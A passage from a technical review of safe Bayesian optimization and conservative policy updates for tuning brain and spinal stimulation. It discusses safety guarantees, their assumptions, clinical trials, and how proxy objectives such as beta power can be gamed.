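Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small drone. In one experiment, it tuned two controller parameters over a range that included values certain to cause a crash, and it tested no unsafe values in 30 flights. The experiment defined safety as a minimum level of performance, so it showed that the search could stay above that minimum but did not test a separate safety constraint.

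The same paper adds contexts, which are conditions that affect the response but the algorithm doesn't choose, such as a robot's battery level. For a patient with Parkinson's disease, the time since the last dose would be a natural context. Results in one context inform predictions in another to the extent that the kernel links them. The guarantee also requires at least one certified setting in every context that arises. If a context has none, the algorithm can stop and ask an expert.

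SafeOpt-MC explores and optimizes at the same time. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then searches within it for the best objective value. During the first stage, a clinician can ask only whether stimulation is comfortable and put off measuring its benefit, which takes longer. The second stage can use any standard optimizer, including one that works from a patient's preferences between settings. In simulations with 100 tests per run, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

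However, if the second stage optimizes beta power, efficient expansion in the first stage could make gaming more likely because it gives the optimizer more settings to search. The first stage removes settings with misleadingly low beta readings only if they also fail a safety constraint.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every setting the algorithm tests during a run meets every constraint. The user chooses *δ*, the acceptable probability of failure. They also prove that after enough tests, the algorithm finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. Both results depend on assumptions that are harder to satisfy in a patient than in a drone.

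**A safe starting point.** The algorithm needs at least one setting that already meets the constraints. With a zero-mean prior like the one in the example, the model cannot show that any setting is safe before the first test. Recent variants that calculate the bounds differently, such as the one in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), still need a safe starting point. In DBS, the clinician's current setting is an obvious candidate if someone has checked it against each constraint. The search will never reach a better range of settings if an unsafe range separates it from the starting point.

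**A smooth response.** The proofs require a limit on how irregular the response is. The usual measure is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions that the kernel defines. A function with a large norm is more irregular by that kernel's standard. If *N* is an upper bound on the norm, the multiplier that makes the proof valid is:

*βₜ* = *N* + *s*√(2(*γₜ*₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/*δ*)))

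*γₜ*₋₁ is the most information that the earlier tests could have provided about the function, and *s* now bounds the spread of the noise. The multiplier grows as tests accumulate because the bounds must hold at every setting and step.

Researchers rarely use this formula because it tends to produce bounds too wide for the search to progress. In the worked example, a multiplier of 6 would lower the bound at 2.0 mA to 0.2, exactly the threshold, and SafeOpt could not certify any other setting as safe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every earlier implementation they know of replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. They ran SafeOpt with a rule-of-thumb multiplier on a synthetic function with a norm of 10, for which the first term of the formula alone would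 be 10. SafeOpt tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

That failure rate comes from one artificial function, and other functions may be much easier. In a related experiment on 100 functions, bounds with a multiplier of 2 failed to contain the true function in about 27% of data sets on average, but the rate varied widely between functions. A constant multiplier is risky even when the model is correct, because it roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, not over the whole run. For a normal distribution, the true score falls below a two-standard-deviation lower bound 2.3% of the time. If 50 independent tests all had lower bounds exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be 68%.

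Sui, Zhuang and colleagues compared StageOpt with a constrained method that controls the risk of each test rather than the risk of the whole run. To keep the total risk over 100 tests to 10%, they limited the constrained method to a 0.1% risk per test. It then explored so cautiously that it failed to find the best setting.

Even with the correct formula, someone still has to supply *N*. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently can't reliably derive it from what they know about a system, and report that a wrong value leads to significant safety violations. Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error. If a reading of 0.8 can be wrong by at most 0.2, the true score is at least 0.6, and the same slope and threshold certify 2.8 mA without the Gaussian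 process. The Gaussian process then affects only which certified setting to try next.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the maximum slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and tries instead to calculate a safe overestimate of the norm from data. For neurostimulation, the slope seems the better choice because a clinician can interpret it as the most that tolerability could fall when the amplitude rises by 0.1 mA. Records of past programming sessions also contain evidence about it. But the bound has to cover the steepest fall anywhere in the range, including one caused by a sudden side effect, which may not appear in the patient's records.

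Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel's parameters before the experiment, because fitting them to data that the algorithm selected can produce bounds that don't contain the true function.

Safe Bayesian optimization needs a correct noise model. The standard theory assumes that measurement errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), the usual bounds also assume that the noise is equally large at every setting. The paper's method relaxes this assumption, which is doubtful in patients because a tremor score could be far noisier at an amplitude where tremor comes and goes than at one that suppresses it completely.

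Sui, Zhuang and colleagues state that their method assumes a static environment, which for a patient means that neither the condition nor the response to stimulation changes over time. SafeOpt builds this assumption into its calculations by intersecting each new interval for the score with the earlier ones, so the lower bound never falls and the safe set never shrinks. A setting certified as safe therefore stays certified even if the patient's response changes. The version by Berkenkamp and colleagues that relies on the Gaussian process alone recalculates the bounds after each test and can withdraw a setting's certification, but it still gives old and new results equal weight, so it responds slowly to change. Effects that persist from one setting to the next cause a similar problem, because the algorithm attributes the whole result to the current setting.

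The algorithm needs a measurement of every constraint from every test. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) studies cases where the algorithm observes the constraint only partly. Such cases are likely to be common in neurostimulation, since a patient may not be able to rate each setting and effects on mood or sleep may take days to appear.

### When the constraint is biased

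Suppose stimulation makes the patient rate every setting 0.2 too high. The estimate at 2.0 mA is then 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the lower bound is 0.8 instead of 0.6. With the same slope and threshold, SafeOpt now certifies settings up to 3.2 mA as safe. The accurate score there could be as low as 0, which is below the threshold of 0.2.

A constant bias of 0.2 has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.2, and more data does not correct it. Repeating the test 25 times would reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.02, but the estimate would remain 1.0. The lower bound would therefore rise to 0.96, so the algorithm would certify settings up to about 3.5 mA as safe.

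A bias that grows with amplitude is worse. Suppose that above 2.0 mA the true score falls by 0.3 per milliamp while the bias rises by the same amount, and that settings above 4.0 mA are unsafe. The two changes cancel, so the rating stays at 0.8. SafeOpt would keep expanding its set of allowed settings until it reached the device's amplitude limit. At 5.0 mA, the true score would be −0.1. The ratings could still satisfy every mathematical assumption, because they would be smooth, stationary and no noisier than expected, so the safety guarantee would hold for the ratings even though the patient's true score was unsafe.

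LoSBO can allow for such a bias if its size has a known limit, because the maximum measurement error it assumes can include systematic error as well as random noise. Suppose random error is at most 0.2 and bias adds at most another 0.2. A reading of 1.0 then implies a true score of at least 0.6, and the certified limit returns to 2.8 mA. But setting the limit on bias requires evidence other than the ratings.

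### How much gaming a constraint allows

Even an accurate constraint only sets a minimum, so a controller can satisfy it and still game the objective. Suppose a controller minimizes beta power while keeping an unbiased score of the patient's movement at or above 0.2. The clinician's setting scores 0.8. If the controller finds a setting with lower beta power and a movement score of 0.25, it will choose that setting, although the patient moves much worse.

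Raising the threshold towards the clinician's result limits this loss but slows exploration. If the lower bound at the clinician's setting is 0.6, a threshold of 0.55 lets the algorithm certify only another 0.1 mA as safe. With a threshold of 0.7, it cannot certify any new settings until measurements are more precise. After 25 tests at the clinician's setting, each requiring the patient to complete a movement assessment, the lower bound would rise to 0.76, which allows one step of about 0.12 mA.

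Each added constraint covers more of the patient's condition but requires another measurement. A controller with constraints on movement and speech could still choose a setting that disturbs sleep, because its safe set does not depend on sleep.

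## Safe optimization of stimulation in animals and patients

The guarantees of safe Bayesian optimization depend on assumptions that no patient fully meets, so they need to be checked in experiments where an algorithm chooses the stimulation. Four experiments provide some evidence, three with a total of 17 patients and one with rats. The source of the scores matters in each experiment, because a single error can corrupt both the objective and the safety constraint if they depend on the same measurement.

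### Spinal cord stimulation

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to improve the grip of a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs). A 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord, and a bad pattern could cause pain or set back the patient's rehabilitation. The team ran 564 trials over 10 weeks. StageOpt chose the electrode pattern, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

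The objective came from comparing each pattern with the one before it. Safety needed a numerical score, because a comparison can show that one pattern is better than another but not whether either exceeds a fixed threshold.

StageOpt tested no unsafe patterns. Even if the trials were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of one unsafe pattern in 190 at 95% confidence. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region within 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, a curve fitted to the results rose clearly above the physician's best choice.

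It is less clear that the algorithm caused this improvement. If the trials were evenly spaced, trial 400 fell in the eighth week, and by then the patient's grip could have improved with practice. StageOpt does not account for such a change, and Sui and colleagues plot ten weeks of results against one fixed level for the physician's choice. Retesting the physician's pattern in the final week would have helped to show whether the improvement came from a better pattern or from the patient getting stronger.

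The trial had separate scores for grip and safety, but the paper does not report who rated safety. If the patient rated both, a stimulation pattern that simply felt pleasant could have raised both scores.

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, worked with a patient with paraplegia, who had an array of 16 contacts implanted at the spinal cord. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, chose which contacts to use and how much current to deliver. The aim was to activate one leg muscle at a time, and the objective was a selectivity index:

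*Mᵢ* = *aᵢ* / (1 + Σ*aⱼ*)

Here *aᵢ* is the normalized electrical response of the target muscle, measured by electromyography (EMG), and the sum covers the other seven muscles in the study. If the target muscle's response is 0.6 and the other responses sum to 0.2, the index is 0.5.

The team first ran 132 trials of settings that therapists commonly use. It then ran another 504 over a month, with the algorithm choosing the settings for 441 and the therapists choosing the rest. Each trial delivered 800 milliseconds of stimulation, which the patient and therapists scored for safety. The index improved for seven of the eight muscles, by 0.097 to 0.380. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best of many noisy readings tends to overstate the true effect. Three of the algorithm's settings received unsafe ratings. They caused large leg movements but no pain or injury.

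That is a good safety record for an algorithm with a permissive safety rule. HdSafeBO accepts a setting if the upper bound on its safety score meets the threshold, whereas SafeOpt requires the lower bound to meet it. In the earlier example with one test at 2.0 mA and a threshold of 0.2, HdSafeBO would accept every amplitude in the table, including 4.0 mA, where the score could be as low as −1.87. Wei and colleagues used a multiplier of 2, so a setting that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of being safe if the model is correct.

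They accept this risk because cautious methods can stop making progress in large searches. In their synthetic problem with 1,000 variables, SafeOpt could not expand its safe set. HdSafeBO made progress, but only 81% of its samples were safe, compared with more than 99% of the settings it chose for the patient.

Clinical knowledge probably explains much of the difference. The team allowed only contact combinations consistent with clinical practice, and Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm could make more unsafe choices on an unexplored problem. HdSafeBO also searches only near the best safe setting found so far and narrows that region after repeated failures.

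The safety calculation also depends on a compressed description of the settings. The team converted each setting into a map of its electric field, then trained a neural network to reduce the map to 16 numbers while preserving the distances between maps. For simulated settings, distances before and after compression correlated at 0.97. Where the compression is poor, two settings with different effects could appear similar, and a safe result for one would wrongly count as evidence that the other is safe.

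Three of HdSafeBO's 441 settings were unsafe, compared with none of the other algorithm's 564, but this difference could be due to chance. If both algorithms had the same underlying rate of unsafe settings, all three would fall in the HdSafeBO trials about 8% of the time. The patients, electrodes and safety scores also differed between the two sets of trials.

In the HdSafeBO trial, the objective came from EMG and the constraint came from people, so an error in one would not automatically affect the other. But selectivity is still a proxy, and in the example above, the index would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 if the sensors on the other muscles came loose and read zero. Even an accurate rise shows only better control of a muscle, and the patient may still be unable to stand or walk.

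### Amplitude limits in deep brain stimulation

*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger et al., 2022) describes a system that changed DBS settings automatically while a smartwatch measured tremor. The team tested it in nine patients with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, a disorder that causes shaking mainly during movement. At first, a clinician set a maximum safe amplitude for the search. The team also tested safe Bayesian optimization, which found the limits of tolerable stimulation on its own.

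The search converged after 15.1 ± 0.7 settings with preset limits and 17.7 ± 4.9 with learned ones. Learning the limits took only 2.6 more settings on average, but it made the length of the search much less predictable.

The best automated settings and the patients' established clinical settings suppressed tremor to a statistically comparable degree. The comparison could have missed a real difference, because a paired test with 15 patients has an 80% chance of detecting only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

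When the limits were preset, the objective came from the watch, which measured tremor, and the constraint came from the clinician, who chose the maximum amplitude. Learned limits also need a separate source, because a watch cannot detect tingling or slurred speech, which someone has to report or observe.

The watch also measures a symptom directly, at a distance from the electrodes, so it avoids several problems with beta power. Its readings could still favor the wrong setting. For example, stimulation that made the arm muscles contract might hold the wrist still and lower the tremor reading while leaving the patient unable to use the hand.

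Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-OPT*, used a memory test to set the limit in rats. They stimulated the brain through several electrodes, an experimental treatment for epilepsy. Strong stimulation can impair spatial memory, and the amplitude that does so varies between animals. The team built a simulation from data on one group of rats, used it to configure the algorithm, and then tested SAFE-OPT and ordinary Bayesian optimization in new rats.

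SAFE-OPT searched for the highest amplitude that did not harm performance on the memory task. It found such an amplitude about as efficiently as the unconstrained method did and never chose one above the animal's safety threshold. This comparison is valuable because the two spinal trials did not include an unconstrained search.

The objective and constraint in this experiment were clearly separate, since the controller set the amplitude and the memory score came from the animal's behaviour. However, amplitude is only a proxy for benefit. If seizure control stopped improving at half the tolerable amplitude, the search would still continue to the tolerable limit.

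Only the memory test stops the search from raising the current, so the result also depends heavily on that test. Scores on such a test partly reflect alertness and movement. If stimulation made a rat more alert, its score could hold steady while its memory got worse, and the search would continue to harmful amplitudes.

### Small effects and the edges of the range

Tremor can respond strongly to stimulation, which helps explain how a search could finish after about 15 settings. Many other outcomes change much less relative to their noise. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) measured this in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* using Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual measurements.

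In the review, 42 studies of drugs or stimulation reported enough information to calculate *d* within subjects. The average *d* was 0.42, and about a third of the studies had effects below 0.2. Typical effects are probably smaller than this average, because the review included only statistically significant results, and only the largest effect when an article reported several measurements of the same outcome.

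Physiological measures such as brain activity had the largest average effect, 0.69. Reaction time, the objective that Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues used in their rats, had the smallest, 0.27. The number of measurements needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/*d*², so detecting an effect on reaction time would take more than six times as many measurements as detecting a physiological one. This creates a practical incentive to optimize a neural signal even when a behavioural measure is closer to what patients need.

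Dastin-van Rijn and Widge then tested whether Bayesian optimization worked when effects were small. They simulated patients whose response depended on amplitude and pulse width, with a curved boundary beyond which stimulation was unsafe. Each search had eight sessions of 150 trials. They scored each method by the true effect of its final setting, as a percentage of the best possible effect.

With effect sizes above 0.3, all five standard methods scored over 80% by the end. At 0.2, the best method scored 70%. At 0.1, the best scored 22%, and only two of the five did better than choosing settings at random.

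The main cause was that the algorithm tended to test settings at the edges of the range. A Gaussian process's predictions are more certain for a setting in the middle because there are results from settings on every side. A setting at the edge has neighbours on only one side, so its uncertainty stays high and the algorithm keeps returning to it. Noise makes this worse by weakening the evidence that would otherwise lead the algorithm away from the edges to settings that work.

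In this simulation, the edges were also bad places to stimulate, because settings at the lower edges delivered no effective dose and settings at the safety boundary were likely to cause side effects. Searches that spent more trials at the edges tended to perform worse, but this accounted for only about 17% of the variation in performance, so other problems must have contributed.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge made two fixes. They replaced the usual kernel with an iterated Brownian bridge kernel, which treats the response at the edges of the range as already known, so the algorithm would gain no information by testing there. This kernel works only at the outer edges, but the safety boundary curves through the interior. They therefore also warped the coordinates, stretching the safe region until its boundary lay along the outer edge.

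Together, the repairs raised the best score at an effect size of 0.1 from 22% to 70%. Early in the search, they also raised the best score across all effect sizes from 7% to 65%.

These gains may be smaller in patients. The researchers gave the optimizer the true safety boundary, which a clinician would often have to estimate. They also built the simulated patients so that the response fell to zero at the edges where the new kernel models the response as constant. They acknowledge that the repaired method cannot find the best setting if it lies on a boundary. This would rule it out for the problem SAFE-OPT solved, because the highest tolerable amplitude is always on the boundary.

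The repairs also conflict with safe Bayesian optimization, which has to test points at the boundary of its safe set to expand the set. StageOpt could avoid this conflict by finding the boundary in its first stage and applying the repairs in its second, but neither paper tests this combination.

Noise would still slow the first stage. Suppose a setting impairs memory by 0.2 standard deviations, and the algorithm needs bounds two standard errors wide to detect it. Without data from neighbouring settings, that takes about 100 memory tests at one setting. The tremor study needed only a few extra settings to learn its limits, but a search that has to detect subtle effects on memory or mood would take far longer.

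### When the response drifts

Longer searches give the patient more time to change. The StageOpt trial took ten weeks, whereas beta power can drift within days.

Time-varying Bayesian optimization allows for drift by reducing the influence of old results. One simple version multiplies the kernel by a factor that shrinks with time:

*k*(*θ*, *θ*′)*ρ*ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of days between two tests, and *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1. When *ρ* is 1, the covariance between two results does not shrink with time. When it is 0.99, one day between tests reduces the covariance by 1%.

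The table uses *ρ* = 0.99 for the earlier example, in which a single test at 2.0 mA gave a safety score of 0.8. It shows the predictions for that amplitude on later days, with a lower bound two standard deviations below the mean.

| Days since the test | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
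| 4 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the setting loses its certification on the fourth day, even though the patient may not have changed. To keep it certified, someone must remeasure its safety at least every three days. Otherwise, the controller has no certified settings left and must stop or return to a setting that a clinician has approved on other grounds. Time-varying bounds also conflict with the original SafeOpt rule that a lower bound never falls.

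Forgetting makes SafeOpt more cautious, but it would make HdSafeBO's optimistic rule less cautious. Suppose a setting scores −0.8, well below the threshold. Its upper bound is −0.59 on the day of the test, so the rule rejects it. As the result ages, the model becomes less certain and the upper bound rises. After 12 days it passes 0.2, and the algorithm could try the harmful setting again.

Someone also has to choose *ρ*. The model will rely on outdated results if *ρ* is too high, and will discard evidence before it has enough to find a small effect if *ρ* is too low. In the simulations by Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, even the repaired method used eight sessions. At one session a week and *ρ* = 0.99, the correlation between the true responses in the first and last sessions would be only 0.61.

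Giving older results steadily less weight suits gradual change, but some changes repeat every day with sleep or medication. For those, the designer can use a weight that falls and then rises again over 24 hours, so that a result from yesterday morning counts more this morning than one from last night.

Neither factor accounts for changes that stimulation itself causes. If a patient in rehabilitation improves because of earlier stimulation, today's response depends on which settings were used before, not only on how long ago they were used. Sui and colleagues suggest modelling these changes explicitly, which would turn the problem into safe reinforcement learning.

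### Whether these trials tested for gaming

These four experiments tested whether an algorithm could avoid side effects while it searched. The objective was a better grip, a more selective muscle response, less tremor or a higher amplitude. Because none of the experiments used a neural signal as the objective, they did not test whether the algorithm would game one.

*Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model* (Grado, Johnson and Netoff, 2018) used the kind of objective that these trials lacked. Its controller has an inner loop that stimulates according to the phase and power of the beta rhythm, and an outer loop that uses Bayesian optimization to find the parameters that minimize beta power. The paper tests the controller only in simulation.

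If the smartwatch system used that objective instead of tremor and kept its preset amplitude limit, it would no longer measure tremor. Its safety record could then look as good as before while the patient's tremor went untreated.

Adding the tremor score as a second objective would help a clinician reject settings that lower beta power but worsen tremor, because the search can show how much one measurement worsens as the other improves. Connolly, Cole and colleagues propose optimizing several objectives together instead of a single biomarker in *Multi-objective data-driven optimization for improving deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*.

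## Conservative policy updates

Conservative updates limit how far a new policy can move from the baseline policy, usually the clinician's rule, or from data already recorded. They are an alternative to safe Bayesian optimization, which certifies settings one at a time. A learned policy assigns a setting to every state the controller can sense, and nobody could test all of those combinations in a patient.

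Four methods make policy updates conservative. A trust region caps the size of each update. A distance penalty lowers the score of a policy that departs from a fixed baseline. Conservative Q-learning gives low values to actions missing from the recorded data. Safe policy improvement keeps the baseline in use until a statistical lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds the baseline's performance.

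### Why staying close limits gaming

Let *z* stand for a situation, meaning a sensed state together with the setting that the controller chooses in it. The proxy score in that situation is the true score plus an error:

*S*(*z*) = *Y*(*z*) + *u*(*z*)

Suppose the error is at most *M* in either direction. The baseline policy spends a share *p*₀(*z*) of its time in each situation, and the new policy spends a share *p*(*z*). A policy's average score is the sum of the scores weighted by these shares. If Δ*S* and Δ*Y* are the new policy's gains over the baseline on the proxy and the true score, then:

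Δ*S* − Δ*Y* = Σ(*p*(*z*) − *p*₀(*z*))*u*(*z*) ≤ *M*Σ|*p*(*z*) − *p*₀(*z*)| = 2*Me*

Here *e* is the total variation between the two policies, or half the sum of the absolute differences. It equals the share of time that the new policy has moved from some situations to others. With *M* = 1 and *e* = 0.1, the proxy gain can exceed the true gain by at most 0.2, so a policy that raises the proxy by 0.5 must raise the true score by at least 0.3, while one that raises the proxy by only 0.15 could lower the true score by 0.05.

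Training algorithms more often control the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ*p*(*z*) ln(*p*(*z*)/*p*₀(*z*))

By Pinsker's inequality, *e* is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 gives *e* ≤ 0.1 and the same maximum excess of 0.2.

A constant error has no effect on this comparison because it affects both policies equally, whereas in safe Bayesian optimization a constant bias in the safety score enlarged the safe set. However, the bound limits only the gaming that the new policy adds. If the clinician's rule already suppresses beta power without helping the patient, a policy close to that rule will do the same.

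The shares must describe situations, but many algorithms compare only the actions. Suppose a baseline policy raises or lowers the amplitude by 0.1 mA at each step with equal probability, and a new policy raises it 55% of the time. At each step, the KL divergence between their choices is 0.005 and the total variation is 0.05. After 100 steps, if the amplitude reaches no limit, it is 1 mA higher on average under the new policy. The total variation between the two distributions of amplitude is then about 0.38, so the possible excess has grown from 0.1 to almost 0.8.

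Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show the same effect in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy reads glucose levels and gives insulin. The proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. One policy gave doses only slightly lower than the baseline's, yet glucose typically ended far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward.

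### Trust regions

A trust-region method collects data with the current policy, estimates which actions did better than average, and changes the policy to favour them. It caps the KL divergence between the current policy and the next one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the cap is there because the estimates are reliable only near the policy that produced the data. The cap therefore guards against errors in estimating the reward a policy will earn, but when the reward itself is wrong, it helps the algorithm steadily optimize the wrong reward.

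The algorithm caps each step relative to the latest policy, so many small steps can carry the controller any distance from the clinician's rule. Measuring every step from a fixed baseline prevents this drift, but the problem returns if a clinic adopts the latest policy as the new baseline after every update. A fixed baseline also goes out of date as the disease progresses or the medication changes, so someone has to decide when to replace it, and a better proxy score is not a good enough reason.

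All of these distances work best with policies that choose at random. If two deterministic policies choose different amplitudes in the same state, the KL divergence between those choices is infinite, even if the amplitudes differ by only 0.1 mA. This matters in clinics because Gao and colleagues chose deterministic policies for their patients, on the grounds that the effectiveness of such policies is easier to demonstrate.

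A distance in physical units would suit such policies better. If the proxy's error changes by at most 0.3 per milliamp, and a new policy shifts the amplitude by an average of 0.1 mA without changing the sensed states, the excess is at most 0.03. Like SafeOpt, this version assumes a maximum slope, and a beta peak that suddenly leaves the monitored band would violate that assumption.

### Distance penalties and heavy-tailed errors

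A distance penalty takes in a fixed baseline and a weight *w*, and the algorithm maximizes:

*S*(*π*) − *w* · KL(*π*, *π*₀)

The algorithm can accept a policy at any distance if the proxy gain is large enough. With *w* = 1, a policy at a KL divergence of 2 is worthwhile whenever it raises the proxy by more than 2. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality only shows that *e* is at most 1, which is always true.

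Even a strict cap on the KL divergence can fail if the proxy's error has no upper limit. The 2*Me* bound needs a finite *M*. Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, making extreme values slightly more frequent can produce a distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

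In the table's example, the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³ under the baseline, for *t* ≥ 1. The new policy raises that chance to 1/*t* without changing the relative probabilities of outcomes on either side of *t*. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, Σ*p*(*z*)²/*p*₀(*z*) − 1.

| Error threshold *t* | Chance under baseline | Chance under new policy | Rise in average error | KL | Chi-squared |
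|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

The proxy rises by 1.5 in every row with no benefit to the patient, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. An implant that takes a reading every 100 milliseconds takes 864,000 a day, so in the first row, an artefact that used to occur about once a day would occur every ten seconds.

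Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure, and the rewards in the three simulated neural controllers described earlier all have a maximum. A score such as 1/*B*, where *B* is beta power, would be much riskier because it grows without limit as *B* approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues also caution that the harmful policies are only one of many kinds that score highly, and training may not find them.

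When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score, a KL penalty provably allows the true score to improve. Independence is doubtful in deep brain stimulation (DBS) because movement artefact depends on whether the treatment has restored movement.

The chi-squared column suggests capping chi-squared divergence as a remedy. This divergence squares the ratio between the new and old frequencies, so it rises sharply when a very rare event becomes common. A version of it, ln(1 + chi-squared), belongs to a family of distances called Rényi divergences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that capping a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the rise in the proxy finite for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones.

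They trained a language model on a reward made heavy-tailed by raising it to a power as high as 10. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model did not rise consistently with the training reward. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two moved together more closely. The stronger reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and the experiments do not measure how often rewards are heavy-tailed without this change.

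### How good the proxy has to be

The 2*Me* bound assumes the worst error everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from how well the proxy and the true score correlate across the situations that the baseline visits. If that correlation is *c* and each gain is in standard deviations of its score under the baseline, they prove that:

Δ*Y* ≥ (1/*c*)(Δ*S* − √((1 − *c*²)*χ*²))

*χ*² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' situations. Suppose it is 0.04 and the new policy raises the proxy by 0.15 standard deviations. If the correlation between the proxy and the true score is 0.9, the true score must rise by at least 0.07. If the correlation is 0.45, the true score could fall by 0.06. Koeglsperger and colleagues report 0.45 as the upper end of the range for beta power and severity across patients. The correlation within one patient may be higher, but someone would have to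 measure it.

At a *χ*² of 0.04, no policy can raise the proxy by more than 0.2 standard deviations. The bound guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − *c*²) of that maximum, where *c* is the correlation. This threshold is 44% for a correlation of 0.9 and 89% for 0.45. A controller with a weak proxy therefore has to use nearly all of its allowed change to raise the proxy before the bound guarantees any improvement.

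Laidlaw and colleagues tested distance penalties in five simulated tasks. In the diabetes task, they obtained these true rewards, in thousands, with higher values better:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on situations | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

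Without a penalty, the controller did far worse than the baseline. A penalty on actions prevented this but brought no improvement over the baseline. A penalty on situations, whether KL or chi-squared, recovered most of the benefit of training on the true reward. Comparing situations instead of actions mattered much more here than replacing KL with chi-squared.

These results are for the best penalty weight in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues found using the true reward. A clinic could find that weight this way only by measuring how patients fared under each one, which would mean trying some bad policies on them.

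Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, choose the policy that performs best under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their lower bound is tighter than the earlier one, guaranteeing a gain of 0.077 instead of 0.070 in the example with a correlation of 0.9. But both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, so the tighter one gives no new assurance for a controller with a weak proxy. The new method's policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's across the tasks, including the diabetes task.

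Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. Nobody can calculate the distance between situations exactly, so a neural network estimates it by learning to tell the two policies' data apart. With too little training, this network underestimated the distance, and the policy reached states that the baseline never visits. The correlation provides no information about those states, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. More training reduced these visits in some tasks. In the diabetes task, they detected no such states, but they acknowledge that the network may have missed rare ones.

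### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small artificial environments such as grids and random networks of states, gave each a true reward, and mixed in a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. That rate describes their mix of environments and provides little evidence about how often the same pattern would occur with a neural controller.

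They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point defined by the share of time it spends in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. An optimizer moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along the face towards a higher proxy score. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, the first part of the path also raises the true reward. After the turn, the true reward may fall. An amplitude limit creates such a face, because a controller at the limit can still raise its proxy score by changing the frequency.

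The stopping rule depends on the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each step, it divides the proxy gain by the distance the policy moved, and training stops when this ratio falls below the sine of the angle times the size of the proxy reward. A larger angle makes training stop sooner. Treating the correlation *c* as the cosine of the angle gives a sine of √(1 − *c*²), which also appears in the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, although the two papers measure distance differently. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees, so training would stop once the ratio dropped below 89% of its maximum.

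With the correct angle, the rule prevented the fall in every run, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the assumed angle is too small, the result can be as bad as optimizing without the rule. They suggest estimating the angle by comparing the proxy with an expensive but accurate measure such as expert judgement. For DBS, clinicians would have to assess patients under a range of policies before training begins.

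### Pessimism about untried settings

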